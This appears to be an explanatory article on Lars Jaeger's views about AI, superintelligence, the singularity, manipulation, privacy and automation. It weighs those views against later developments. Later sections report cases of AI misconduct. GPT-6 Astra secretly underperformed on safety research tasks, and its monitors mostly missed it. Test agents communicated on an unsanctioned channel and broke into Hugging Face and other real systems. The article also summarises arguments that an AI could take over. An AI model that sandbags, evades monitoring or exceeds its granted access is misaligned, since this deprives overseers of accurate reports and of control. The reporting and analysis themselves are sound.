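# Lars Jaeger on artificial intelligence and superintelligence

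## Who Lars Jaeger is and what Jaeger has written on technology

Lars Jaeger (1969–2024) was a Swiss-German physicist, investment manager and science author. From at least 2017, Jaeger wrote about artificial intelligence (AI) in books for general readers and on a blog in German and English, usually as part of a broader discussion of how science and technology affect human life. Jaeger believed that AI would surpass humans and might take control of their future, and that it was already concentrating power and weakening privacy and work. Jaeger argued that the public, rather than a handful of companies, should decide how AI develops.

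### From chaos theory to hedge funds

Jaeger came from Heidelberg and studied physics and philosophy at the University of Bonn and the École Polytechnique in Paris. According to the profile on Jaeger's website, Jaeger then completed a doctorate in theoretical physics at the Max Planck Institute for the Physics of Complex Systems in Dresden and stayed there for postdoctoral work. Jaeger's field was non-linear dynamics, the study of systems, such as the weather, in which a tiny difference at the start can grow into a very large one later. Several of Jaeger's papers from the late 1990s are about how to recover the rules behind a chaotic series of measurements when random noise blurs it.

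In a November 2017 interview with ruprecht, Heidelberg's student newspaper, Jaeger said the main reason for leaving research was that it felt narrow. Past a certain point, the work concerned topics that, loosely speaking, only five or six people in the world cared about. Jaeger said young scientists start out euphoric, each feeling like the new Einstein, and at some point notice that they are only competing with the postdoc next door. Jaeger lost that euphoria about the research, but not about science as such. Career planning also played a part in the decision.

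In 1997 Jaeger moved into finance and spent two years designing econometric and mathematical models at Olsen & Associates, a quantitative research company in Zurich, according to InformIT's author page *Lars Jaeger*. Jaeger then co-founded saisGroup, a hedge fund asset manager that merged with the Swiss firm Partners Group in 2001, and stayed on as a partner for eight years. In 2010 Jaeger started a new company, Alternative Beta Partners.

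Its name refers to the idea for which Jaeger was best known in the hedge fund industry. Hedge funds charge high fees for what they present as their managers' skill. "Alternative beta" is the part of their returns that comes instead from taking on identifiable kinds of risk, and investors can get that part more cheaply. The website profile credits Jaeger alone with coining the term in 2003. The obituary in BAI's *Newsletter IV/2024* (2024), the bulletin of Germany's association for alternative investments, also credits two researchers, Bill Fung and David Hsieh. It describes Jaeger as an early advocate of transparency and independent risk management in a business that had little of either. Jaeger worked for the asset manager GAM from 2014 to 2023 and died on 21 June 2024, aged 54.

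Jaeger came to AI from physics and finance, and wrote about it as an informed outsider rather than a builder of AI systems. Jaeger's writing could not take account of developments in AI since the middle of 2024.

### The books and the blog

Jaeger's first two books on science were a general history of the natural sciences (2014) and a study of science and spirituality (2016). Four later books relate to technology.

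- *Supermacht Wissenschaft* (2017), or "Superpower Science", surveys 14 fields of research that Jaeger expected to reshape human life, and asks who is steering them.
- *The Second Quantum Revolution* (2018), in German *Die zweite Quantenrevolution*, explains the newest quantum technologies, quantum computers among them.
- *Mehr Zukunft wagen* (2019), roughly "Daring more future", confronts the technological upheavals that Jaeger saw leading to a "human crisis".
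- *Where Is Science Leading Us?* (2023), written with Michel Dacorogna, follows science and technology over the past 60 years and proposes ways to steer them.

Dacorogna, like Jaeger, is a theoretical physicist who went into finance, and he was once deputy chief risk officer of the reinsurance company SCOR. Booksellers date their joint book to 2023 or 2024, because the first edition is dated 2023 and the paperback is listed under 2024. The book also has a German edition.

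AI moved up in these books over time. In 2017 it was fourth of the 14 fields, and when ruprecht's interviewer asked about CRISPR, a precise gene-editing tool, Jaeger called it perhaps the most important of the technologies behind the coming change. Six years later, the publisher's description of Jaeger and Dacorogna lists AI first among the developments that affect people directly, ahead of brain enhancement and nanotechnology in the body. It also includes human extinction among the risks that technology has brought. AI is also the first of 17 technologies in the German edition's overview chapter. List order is weak evidence of what an author thinks matters most, but both the description and the chapter put AI first. Jaeger was also preparing a book on nuclear fusion and another on AI.

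Both the 2017 and 2023 books have a late chapter on the "myth of the invisible hand", the old idea that markets produce good results without anybody planning them, and both end with the question of how society should shape technology.

Jaeger also wrote a blog between books. Its posts from 2021 cover the summer floods in Germany and Switzerland, 3D-printed meat, the state of quantum computing, and scientists who opposed measures against Covid, and they include an obituary of the physicist Steven Weinberg. AI was a recurring subject. Jaeger also published on SciLogs, a German platform for science blogs.

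Readers can check Jaeger's views on AI without buying the books by reading the blog essays, a guest article, the ruprecht interview, and a free sample of *Supermacht Wissenschaft*, which contains the preface and most of the first chapter's opening survey. The sample ends on page 40, long before the chapter that discusses AI at length. The books' tables of contents are also free, but they show only which subjects Jaeger covers.

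### The bus with nobody at the wheel

Jaeger first set out his whole position in *Supermacht Wissenschaft*, whose preface begins with science fiction. In the middle of the 22nd century, a bodiless intelligence rules the Earth and controls the internet and all data streams. Humanity has split into three kinds. Some people have improved genes and brains and live without limit. Others are immortal cyborgs, part human and part machine, whose brains connect directly to quantum computers. The rest have no upgrades and about as many rights as apes have today.

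Jaeger does not offer this as a forecast. The preface presents it alongside the predictions of the physicist Michio Kaku, who expects people to have perfected their bodies and multiplied their mental powers by 2100, and Jaeger concedes that Kaku's scenarios are controversial. More modestly, Jaeger calls it indisputable that researchers are now laying the foundations of such technologies, just as researchers in the 18th and 19th centuries did for cars and aircraft. But breakthroughs that once took decades now come, in Jaeger's phrase, at a monthly pace.

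Jaeger organises the book around the image of a safari. In the first part, the readers sit safely in a bus and look out with excitement at the inventions of science as if at exotic animals. In the second part, they notice that the animals are looking back and that nobody is driving. The passengers lost control of the bus while they were enjoying the view, and the trip may end in a waterhole or against a termite mound. The third part is about getting someone into the driver's seat and deciding together where to go and where not to go. Jaeger promised that if this succeeds, people can look forward to less illness, less work, more happiness and more meaning. The last chapter is a manifesto.

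The chapters don't follow the safari neatly. The supposedly carefree first part already has a chapter on the dangers of unsteered progress, with sections on inequality, future wars, AI, energy and climate change.

Chapter 1 argues that the future has already arrived. Jaeger wrote that life in 1993 was not so different from life in 1970, but that 2017 had little in common with 1993. In earlier centuries one science at a time led the way: mechanics, then electricity, then chemistry, then atomic and quantum physics. Now many fields advance at once and contribute to each other. To show how little of this the public notices, Jaeger listed things that scientists could already do by 2017. Paralysed people had walked again with the help of medical technology, people had steered robots by thought alone, and researchers had wired animal brains together so that they acted as one. The list includes both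 animal experiments and first trials of products. It illustrates the breadth of research vividly but does not measure how fast progress is speeding up. The chapter bases that claim on comparisons like the one between 1970, 1993 and 2017.

In the ruprecht interview, Jaeger compared the present to what the philosopher Karl Jaspers called the "Axial Age", the centuries from 800 to 200 BC, which were a turning point in human thought and religion. He believed that humanity now stands at a similarly important fork. He said that people had used technology to change nature for two or three hundred years and were now beginning to change themselves.

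The survey of the 14 fields follows. Jaeger's word for each is *Schlüsseltechnologie*, "key technology":

| Area | Key technologies, with Jaeger's numbering |
|---|---|
| Matter and energy | quantum technologies (1), nanotechnology (2), energy technology (12) |
| Life and the body | gene technology (3), biosensors (8), stem cells (9), life extension (10), food technology (11), synthetic life (14) |
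| Mind | neuro-enhancement (6), "consciousness technology", meaning virtual reality (7) |
| Computing and data | AI (4), networked industry (5), Big Data (13) |

Jaeger did not group the fields this way and would probably have objected, having insisted in the chapter that they interlock. For instance, companies and states use Big Data, very large collections of data about people's behaviour, to predict and influence what people do, and AI does much of the predicting. Jaeger gives each field two or three pages and ends with a sentence or two set apart from the text, often an alarming one. In a footnote, Jaeger sets the survey's horizon at nearer 20 years than 50, because it is too easy to make predictions that one will no longer have to answer for.

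AI comes up several more times after that. The chapter on dangers has a section on AI, and the chapter on remaking human beings has one on "networked superintelligences". The longest discussion, at more than 20 pages, takes up the second half of chapter 6, whose title describes the technological singularity as the end of the line.

It is hard to judge how critics received Jaeger's work. A publicity sheet for his book quotes one press review, from the German engineers' newspaper *VDI Nachrichten*, which said that Jaeger managed to explain complex processes without moralizing, and that the book is not light reading. Since publicity sheets do not quote bad reviews, this is some evidence of the book's style but very little evidence of whether experts accepted its claims.

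### Deep learning, superintelligence and singularity

Most of Jaeger's argument about AI depends on three terms. The first is deep learning, the method behind most of today's AI. It trains artificial neural networks, called "deep" only because they have many layers, to find patterns themselves from large amounts of data or experience. Each layer consists of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes a new number on. During training, a procedure compares the network's output with the correct result, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. After millions of these steps, the weights encode a skill that no programmer wrote down.

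Jaeger introduced the method through two board games. A chess computer can get far by calculating possible moves and replies as deeply as it can, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Go has few rules but far more possible positions, and Jaeger held that it depends more on intuition and creativity than on calculation, so a machine has to learn it much as a person does. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Jaeger stressed that AlphaGo was more than a fast calculator, since it consisted mostly of neural networks that learn, and was even tempted to call these networks "living". That word is a flourish, but the rest of Jaeger's case relies on the point that a method which learns is not tied to a single task. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Jaeger expected machines that learn to become useful across a much wider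 range of work.

A superintelligence, meaning an artificial intelligence superior to humans in most or all cognitive abilities, would be at the far end of that range. AlphaGo is not a superintelligence, however well it plays Go, because it can do nothing else. The term describes what a system can do and doesn't imply consciousness, feelings or ill will.

The technological singularity is the moment after which machine-driven progress is too fast for humans to follow or predict. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, whom Jaeger quoted in 2017, popularized the term in the 1990s. A superintelligence could exist without a singularity if science continued at a pace people could still follow. Jaeger connected the two ideas through a feedback loop in which intelligent machines speed up science and so build still more intelligent machines.

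## The case that AI will surpass humans and take control

Jaeger's argument for this fits on about two pages of *Supermacht Wissenschaft*. They make up the entry on AI in the survey of key technologies, and the entry's subtitle, "Control over our lives", already gives away the conclusion. Jaeger argued in this order:

1. AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in 2016 showed the public how far learning machines had come.
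2. Deep learning makes machine intelligence broader, so computers will no longer be limited to one task.
3. Researchers are making great advances towards copying human intelligence and then exceeding it. The result would be a superintelligence.
4. A superintelligence would set off the feedback loop, and humans could no longer keep up intellectually.
5. Some scientists expect that within decades, or even years, a superintelligence will take control of human lives and the human future.

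The claim about breadth was a forecast in 2017, and it has come true. The same general-purpose models now write software and prove theorems.

The entry leaves out the arithmetic behind the feedback loop, which runs away only if the gains come faster than the difficulties. If a superintelligence needs two years to build a better successor, and each later generation needs half as long as the one before, the waiting times are 2, 1, ½ and ¼ years and so on. Their total never exceeds 4 years, however many generations follow. In general, if the first generation takes T years and each later one takes r times as long as its predecessor, the total stays below T/(1 − r), provided that r is less than 1. If the remaining problems instead get harder, so that each generation takes 10% longer than the last, machines still build better machines, but the pace falls and people have time to follow.

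The last claim, about control, does not follow from the others. A system could be better than every human scientist and still govern nobody.

### AlphaGo Zero

In *Worries about Artificial Intelligence*, a guest article for the network-cabling company R&M, Jaeger used AlphaGo Zero, the successor to AlphaGo, to show how fast AI learns. It played 4.9 million games within three days, or about 19 a second. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. AlphaGo Zero then beat its predecessor 100 games to 0.

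AlphaGo first studied thousands of games between people, but AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explained in *AlphaGo Zero* that the system began with a neural network that knew nothing about Go and placed stones at random. A search program used the network to look ahead and choose moves. After each round of games, the training procedure adjusted the network to predict the moves and the winner more accurately. The improved network made the search stronger, which produced better games for the next round of training. After 40 days, the system outplayed the version that had beaten Ke Jie, then the world's top player. It ran on 4 of Google's specialised AI chips, while the version that beat Lee Sedol had used 48.

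Demis Hassabis, one of AlphaGo Zero's creators, said the program was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". Jaeger called that food for thought, and it is. AlphaGo Zero is a real, small-scale example of a feedback loop, but it improved only at playing Go, using a procedure that people designed.

Go also suits this method unusually well, because a computer can play out any position exactly and the rules settle who won. Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help* names drug composition, protein folding and particle physics as other candidates, because computers can simulate them well. Discover was more cautious and compared building an AI with general knowledge to landing on Mars. So AlphaGo Zero is strong evidence for Jaeger's point about speed but much weaker evidence for the point about breadth. It also fits poorly with the guest article's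 account of AI's progress, which credits training on masses of labelled data, because AlphaGo Zero had no such data.

### From "some scientists" to "sooner or later"

In the 2017 book, Jaeger attributes the prediction that a superintelligence will take control to "some scientists". Jaeger is less guarded in the English essay *Key technology Artificial Intelligence*, which is undated but must be later than the book because it discusses novels from 2018. The essay states that AI will "sooner or later" be superior to human intelligence in most, perhaps all, cognitive areas, including intuition, creativity and the ability to grasp other people's emotions.

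Jaeger gave no new argument for the stronger claim, and the passage on deep learning is close to the one in the book. "Sooner or later" also sets no date, so waiting could never prove the claim wrong.

Jaeger's essay is milder than his book on the question of AI taking control. It discusses the feedback loop and Vernor Vinge's warning that the human era will end, then turns to jobs, inequality and surveillance, which were already causing trouble. Unlike the book, it doesn't mention a superintelligence taking over.

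### Vinge's deadline

Vinge predicted in 1993 that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years. Jaeger noted that this meant by 2023 and wrote that humanity was well on the way to meeting the prediction.

Vinge was less exact. In the body of *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also predicted the *means* to create superhuman intelligence, and people could have the means for some time before they managed to use them.

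If the forecast means a superintelligence by 2023, it failed. The best-known system of that year, OpenAI's GPT-4, wrote fluent text and working code and did well in many professional exams, but it also invented facts and made mistakes in simple reasoning. Jaeger had already backed away from the forecast around New Year 2023, writing in *What we can expect from 2023* that strong AI was "still far away from us". Jaeger defined strong AI as a system that recognises and defines tasks for itself and builds up the knowledge it needs for them. A machine without those abilities could hardly outdo people in most cognitive areas. The post mentions neither Vinge nor ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI had released a month earlier. The English titles on Jaeger's blog stop around January 2023, and none is about ChatGPT. Chapter 9 of the book with Dacorogna has headings on superhuman intelligence and machine consciousness,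 but it is not free to read.

Vinge's range has four years left, and the forecast looks much better in December 2026 than it did in 2023. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. Live Science (September 2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. The analyst djbinder (December 2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

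These results bear on Jaeger's claim about creativity. Most of them did not come from searching for counterexamples, which depends more on patience than on ideas. djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

Mathematicians disagree about how significant this is. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they regard solutions as a stand-in for the real goal of understanding. Mathematics is also only one cognitive area, and it resembles Go in that a computer can check the result, provided the proof is fully formalised.

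The claim that AI has passed humans in "all" areas may not be testable. The AI researcher Julian Togelius (2025) considered a definition of human-level AI that covers whatever people may one day find important. A carpenter 2,000 years ago, for example, could not have known that the world would need software engineers. Togelius argued that under this definition, people would have to wait through decades of social change to learn whether a system was good enough. Jaeger's weaker wording, "most" areas, is easier to test.

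Forecasters still disagree widely about what comes next. The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario that FU Berlin describes as offering two futures, one with a race for AI supremacy and one with more cooperation. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the group's authors all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a lot. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The researcher Ege Erdil is much more doubtful. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Jaeger's 2017 horizon was closer to 20 years than 50, or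 roughly 2037, which no longer looks extreme.

### The feedback loop in 2026

Much of this disagreement is about the feedback loop. The AI Futures Project's main evidence for its shorter forecast is an estimate that AI already speeds up research at one laboratory.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. A research project needs all its parts, so the slowest one can hold back the rest.

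In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, October 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*). About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This account is hard to reconcile with a statement a month later by Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the laboratory, who called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (The News International, November 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*).

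Jaeger was right that intelligent machines would help build more intelligent ones. But the singularity depends on each round coming faster than the last, which these figures do not yet establish.

### Quantum computers as an accelerator

Jaeger also expected quantum computing to advance AI. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a superposition, a weighted combination of both. Describing n qubits takes 2ⁿ weights, about a thousand for 10 qubits and about a million for 20. Jaeger explained that a quantum computer calculates on many such states in parallel, and promised "virtually immeasurable" possibilities for processing information. Neural networks consist of huge amounts of arithmetic, so a physicist would understandably expect such a machine to make AI much stronger. In *The Tyranny of the Butterfly*, a 2018 review of a thriller by the German novelist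 Frank Schätzing, Jaeger again pointed to the "enormous possibilities" that a quantum computer would open for AI.

This overstates what parallel states can do. Measuring the qubits gives only one of the possible results, and the rest are lost. A quantum algorithm is useful only if it makes the wrong answers cancel out and the right ones reinforce each other, and researchers know how to do this only for certain problems. Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm finds the factors of large numbers exponentially faster than the classical methods of its day. Lov Grover's algorithm searches N unsorted items in roughly √N steps, or about a thousand steps for a million items, which is a useful but much smaller speedup. For many everyday computations, nobody knows of any large gain. The book chapter *Superintelligenz durch Quantencomputer?* (2024) is more optimistic and describes an exponential increase in computing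 capacity, but even there the logical limits of computability remain, so a quantum computer can't solve a problem that no algorithm can solve.

Many quantum machine learning models suffer from "barren plateaus", regions where changing the model's settings hardly changes the error, so training has no direction to follow. In *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?*, Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues (2025) found that common ways of avoiding this problem often make the model so simple that an ordinary computer can imitate it, sometimes after first collecting data from a quantum device. They leave room for exceptions, but quantum computers are not a general way to speed up AI.

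AI has now also helped quantum computing, which fits Jaeger's idea that the key technologies strengthen each other. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that an internal version of its model Claude had found. It attacks certain problems in lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to withstand quantum computers. Its running time is "quasi-polynomial", which means it grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (November 2026), in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, concluded that the algorithm does not break the US standards based on lattices, though the group expects the attack to improve.

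### Schätzing's hidden superintelligence

In Schätzing's novel, an AI grows into a superintelligence, takes over technological progress and leaves humans behind. The novel dramatizes the feedback loop Jaeger describes, though he found its plot far-fetched. As a physicist, he objected to the characters' travel between parallel universes. Schätzing takes these universes from Hugh Everett's "many-worlds" interpretation of quantum theory, but in that theory no event in one world can affect another.

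Jaeger took the technology more seriously. In one of Schätzing's scenarios, AI combined with quantum technology, genetic engineering and biotechnology becomes a military threat that ends humanity. People are part of this danger, since the novel's villains use the new inventions in South Sudan's civil war. Jaeger also stressed that modern technologies can produce results that even experts don't fully understand. The novel's AI hides its abilities from its creators "for strategic reasons".

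Something like this has since happened in a laboratory. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research, and about 16% when it presented the work as research on making AI more capable. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The company linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts but did not find the exact cause. This is much less than Schätzing's scheming machine, but it means that a developer can misjudge what its own system can do.

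Jaeger's review also discusses whether a machine can be aware of itself. Schätzing says it can, while Jaeger called this a deep philosophical problem and left it unanswered. The argument about superintelligence doesn't depend on the answer, because a machine could speed up science whether or not it felt anything. *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2015), a German discussion paper by Mannino, Althaus, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and others, likewise treats superintelligence and artificial consciousness in separate sections. AI companies haven't settled the question either. Anthropic is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, while Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, argues that AI systems are not conscious, as Business Standard (October 2026) reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain?*.

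### Why would a machine take control?

In the texts that are free to read, Jaeger never explains what goals a superintelligence would have. The closest they come is the novel's AI, which has "strategic reasons", but the review does not explain what the strategy is for.

Jaeger's argument works better if losing control means that people end up approving whatever machines recommend, rather than that machines seize power. This may happen if people can no longer follow what machines discover and build, because then they can't judge it. That outcome follows fairly naturally from the feedback loop and doesn't require machines to have goals of their own. It also fits the image of the safari bus with nobody at the wheel.

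Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence could actively take control. Soares presented the book to German readers in acTVism's *Forscher warnt: „Übermenschliche KI würde uns alle töten“* (2025). Developers train an AI rather than write its goals line by line, so they cannot be sure what it will end up pursuing. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off. A superintelligence could therefore push people aside without hating them. Mannino and colleagues had already argued that such risks deserve serious attention even if their probability is low.

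Two sets of incidents in 2026 give this argument some support. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, by the evaluator METR (August 2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) described four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

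Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish capability from power, arguing that even a very capable system gets power over important decisions only if people give it access. They expect organisations to demand reliable performance in minor matters first. The cognitive scientist Frank Jäkel raises a different doubt in TU Darmstadt's *New book on AI capabilities by Frank Jäkel* (2025). He thinks people credit machines with human intelligence too quickly and so overlook the real opportunities and risks. His concern is a good reason to be careful about using words like "motive" when a program breaks into a server.

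The break-ins are a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's position, because the agents obtained access that nobody had meant to give them. They are also weaker evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares than they first appear, because agents that attack a website to find out how a test is scored are still trying to do well on the test, which is very different from trying to rule people.

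## Data, manipulation, jobs and the US–China race

In his essay *Key technology Artificial Intelligence*, Jaeger argues that the AI systems companies and governments own today are already causing "dramatic social and political shifts." These systems are much weaker than a superintelligence, and most of the essay doesn't depend on one. They threaten jobs, help their owners manipulate and watch people, and may determine which country dominates the others.

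### Reading character from a voice

Jaeger expected software that recognises emotions, which programmers call "affective computing", to become a standard part of AI within a few years. It could help machines that care for people or support therapy. But a machine that can tell when somebody is lonely or angry can also pick the message most likely to sway them at that moment. Jaeger feared that machines would manipulate emotions more effectively than humans can.

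Jaeger's main example was Precire Technologies, a company in Aachen that sold personality profiles of job applicants. Its developers trained neural networks on voice data and psychological profiles from about 5,000 people. Jaeger wrote that the software could produce "a very accurate personality profile" from a voice alone, and that AI would soon read people better than they can read themselves.

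*Communication* (Tangens, 2019), a speech that gave Precire a negative prize for privacy offenders, described how Precire's software assessed applicants. An applicant talked to a computer on the telephone for 15 minutes about, say, a typical Sunday. The software then reportedly split the recording into more than 500,000 features, searched its database for people who talked in a similar way, and used their test results to deduce the applicant's character.

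According to AlgorithmWatch's *Defective computing*, the business psychologist Uwe Kanning found no study of the software that was independent of the vendor. Kanning compared the method to noticing that a very good salesman takes size 47 shoes and then hiring only people with size 47 feet. Precire's chief executive, Thomas Belker, replied that the psychological profile used only language, such as choice of words and sentence structure, and not pitch or other qualities of the voice. If Belker was right, Jaeger was mistaken about how Precire worked.

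The training method is also a problem for Jaeger's claim. The networks were trained to reproduce the results of psychological tests, which rely heavily on what people report about themselves. Even a network that did this perfectly would only predict an applicant's answers, and its description of the applicant would be no more accurate than the applicant's own.

Research on similar tools is mixed. Auburn University's *How well can an AI chatbot measure your personality?* reports that a chatbot inferred personality traits as well as or better than ordinary questionnaires, which supports Jaeger. In *Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring*, Dukanovic and Krpan analysed 159 real candidates and found that the chatbot reduced people's tendency to make themselves look good, but that its scores had less predictive value than standard tests. SIOP's *Research Brief of Hickman et al.'s (2022)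 Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* reports that automated video interviews were valid for only some traits. The models used to score the interviews worked better when they learned from interviewers' ratings than from interviewees' ratings of themselves. Stern, Schild and colleagues point out in *Do voices carry valid information about a speaker's personality?* that most research on the sound of a speaker's voice had studied what listeners believe about the speaker, which leaves open whether the listeners are right.

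Precire survived the criticism and became VIER Precire in July 2021, as VIER's *Change of name* (2021) announced. VIER's undated brochure *Speech Impact* mentions a main study with more than 25,000 participants and still offers the technology to recruiters. In a sales post for the same company, *How does emotion analysis work and what do my customers have from it?*, Rickes advises call centres to use emotion analysis on job applicants.

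Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines extend the ban to job applicants, but limit it to systems that use biometric data, such as a face or the sound of a voice. Software that analyses only words is therefore exempt, which gives Belker's reply to the critics some legal importance. The ban also doesn't cover inferring personality traits such as agreeableness, because they aren't emotions. A call centre may still use software to detect that a customer is angry, because the ban protects workers rather than customers. This use is closer to the manipulation Jaeger worried about.

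### Keeping people watching

Jaeger's other example came from Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google. Harris reported that YouTube has digital simulations of almost two billion people, based on what they watch, and uses them to find the videos that will keep each person on the platform longest. A researcher at ETH Zurich similarly warned in Schweizer Monat that computer simulations can be used to experiment with a person's "digital twin" to discover how best to influence that person.

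In 2016 Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin of Google described how YouTube recommends videos. One neural network turns a user's history into a list of numbers and uses it to narrow millions of videos down to hundreds. A second network ranks those by how long the user is likely to watch. Harris was right that the system is designed to maximise viewing time, but "simulation" is a strong word for something so far from a model of a person's mind.

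Harris also said (quoted in Willison 2019) that YouTube would always steer people toward "Crazytown", the extreme end of its range, because they would watch more. Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, using the browsing records of 1,181 Americans. A small group accounted for most of the time spent watching extremist channels. Its members tended to hold strong racial or gender resentments already, and many subscribed to such channels or followed links from other websites. YouTube rarely recommended the channels to anyone else. But the records date from 2020, after YouTube had changed its recommendations, so Harris may have been right about the earlier system.

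Jaeger's claim that the big data collectors had also become dominant forces in election campaigns is much harder to establish. MediaWell's *On Digital Disinformation and Democratic Myths* argues that direct effects on voters are rare, and that even the influence of Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that targeted American voters in 2016, is disputed. *Auswirkungen Systemischer Risiken* (2025), from the Berlin institute HIIG, likewise warns against assuming that disinformation changed an election just because it was present. It adds that people's belief that they are surrounded by disinformation, whether correct or not, lowers their trust in institutions.

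Chatbots provide better evidence for Jaeger's warning about manipulation than YouTube does. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss politics with 19 language models. The models changed people's opinions. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51%, whereas tailoring the arguments to the individual helped much less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. So machines can manipulate people, but so far this has not required much information about the person.

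### Privacy

Jaeger described how companies and governments collect data through televisions and Xbox consoles. He also cited a 2016 lawsuit in which a customer sued the maker of a networked vibrator that had recorded how its owner used it. The company later settled for several million dollars. With face recognition and enough cameras, Jaeger added, software can track a person's movements in real time.

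Jaeger quoted Eric Schmidt, who said in 2009, when he was head of Google, that people who want to keep something secret perhaps shouldn't be doing it. Schmidt added that search engines keep people's data for some time and that American authorities could demand it. This second remark supports Jaeger's argument better than the first, because it shows how data that a company collects for advertising can end up with the state.

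Helbing, Frey and colleagues had the same worry. In *Digitale Demokratie statt Datendiktatur*, they warned that Big Data combined with "nudging", or steering people's choices without forbidding anything, could let algorithms control citizens remotely.

For Jaeger, China shows what happens when no democratic control limits a government's use of data. In *With artificial intelligence to the top of the world*, Jaeger described a "complete absence of any data protection laws" there and called it one of China's biggest competitive advantages. This is out of date, because China has had a Personal Information Protection Law since November 2021. The law requires companies to have consent or another legal ground before they use personal data. It also covers state bodies, but Jaeger's warning about the government is less outdated than the one about companies, because the law leaves state bodies wide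 room to use data for their official duties and China has no independent courts to restrain them.

### Half of all occupations

Jaeger expected the digital economy to produce a few winners and many losers. One company can serve the whole world with a program, because another copy costs almost nothing. Jaeger wrote that up to 50% of today's professions would probably be superfluous within 25 years, and that the change would also affect doctors, lawyers and teachers. Inequality would then no longer come from exploitation but from the "social insignificance" of many groups. The historian Yuval Noah Harari made a similar argument in *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018). Exploited workers can at least go on strike, because somebody needs their work.

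Jaeger gave no source for the 50%. It probably comes from *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They and a group of machine learning researchers judged by hand whether computers could do the work of 70 occupations. A statistical model then used those judgements to estimate the probability of automation for all 702 occupations in the study, and "high risk" meant a probability above 70%. Another possible source is Kai-Fu Lee's *AI Superpowers* (2018), which Jaeger praised. Lee estimated that it would be technically possible to automate 40 to 50% of American jobs within 10 to 20 years.

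Both estimates are about what machines could do. Jaeger turned them into a forecast of what would become superfluous, a stronger claim, since employers may find a machine too expensive or customers may prefer a person. The estimates also depend heavily on the method. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn (2016) looked at individual workers' tasks, which vary widely within an occupation, and found that only 9% of jobs in 21 OECD countries were highly automatable.

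Jaeger saw a greater risk to academics' jobs than Frey and Osborne, probably his source, who put the chance of automation below 5% for doctors, lawyers and primary school teachers. His view looks better now that language models can draft contracts and answer medical questions.

It is too early to judge Jaeger's forecast. The essay dates from 2018 or later and refers to 2023 as a future year, so its 25-year forecast period ends between about 2043 and 2047. If half of all occupations disappeared at a steady rate over 25 years, between a tenth and a fifth would already be gone, and nothing like that has happened. But Jaeger expected progress to accelerate, so a slow start doesn't refute the forecast. The words "up to" also make it hard to refute, because a loss of 10% would be compatible with "up to 50%".

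### Does data decide who leads?

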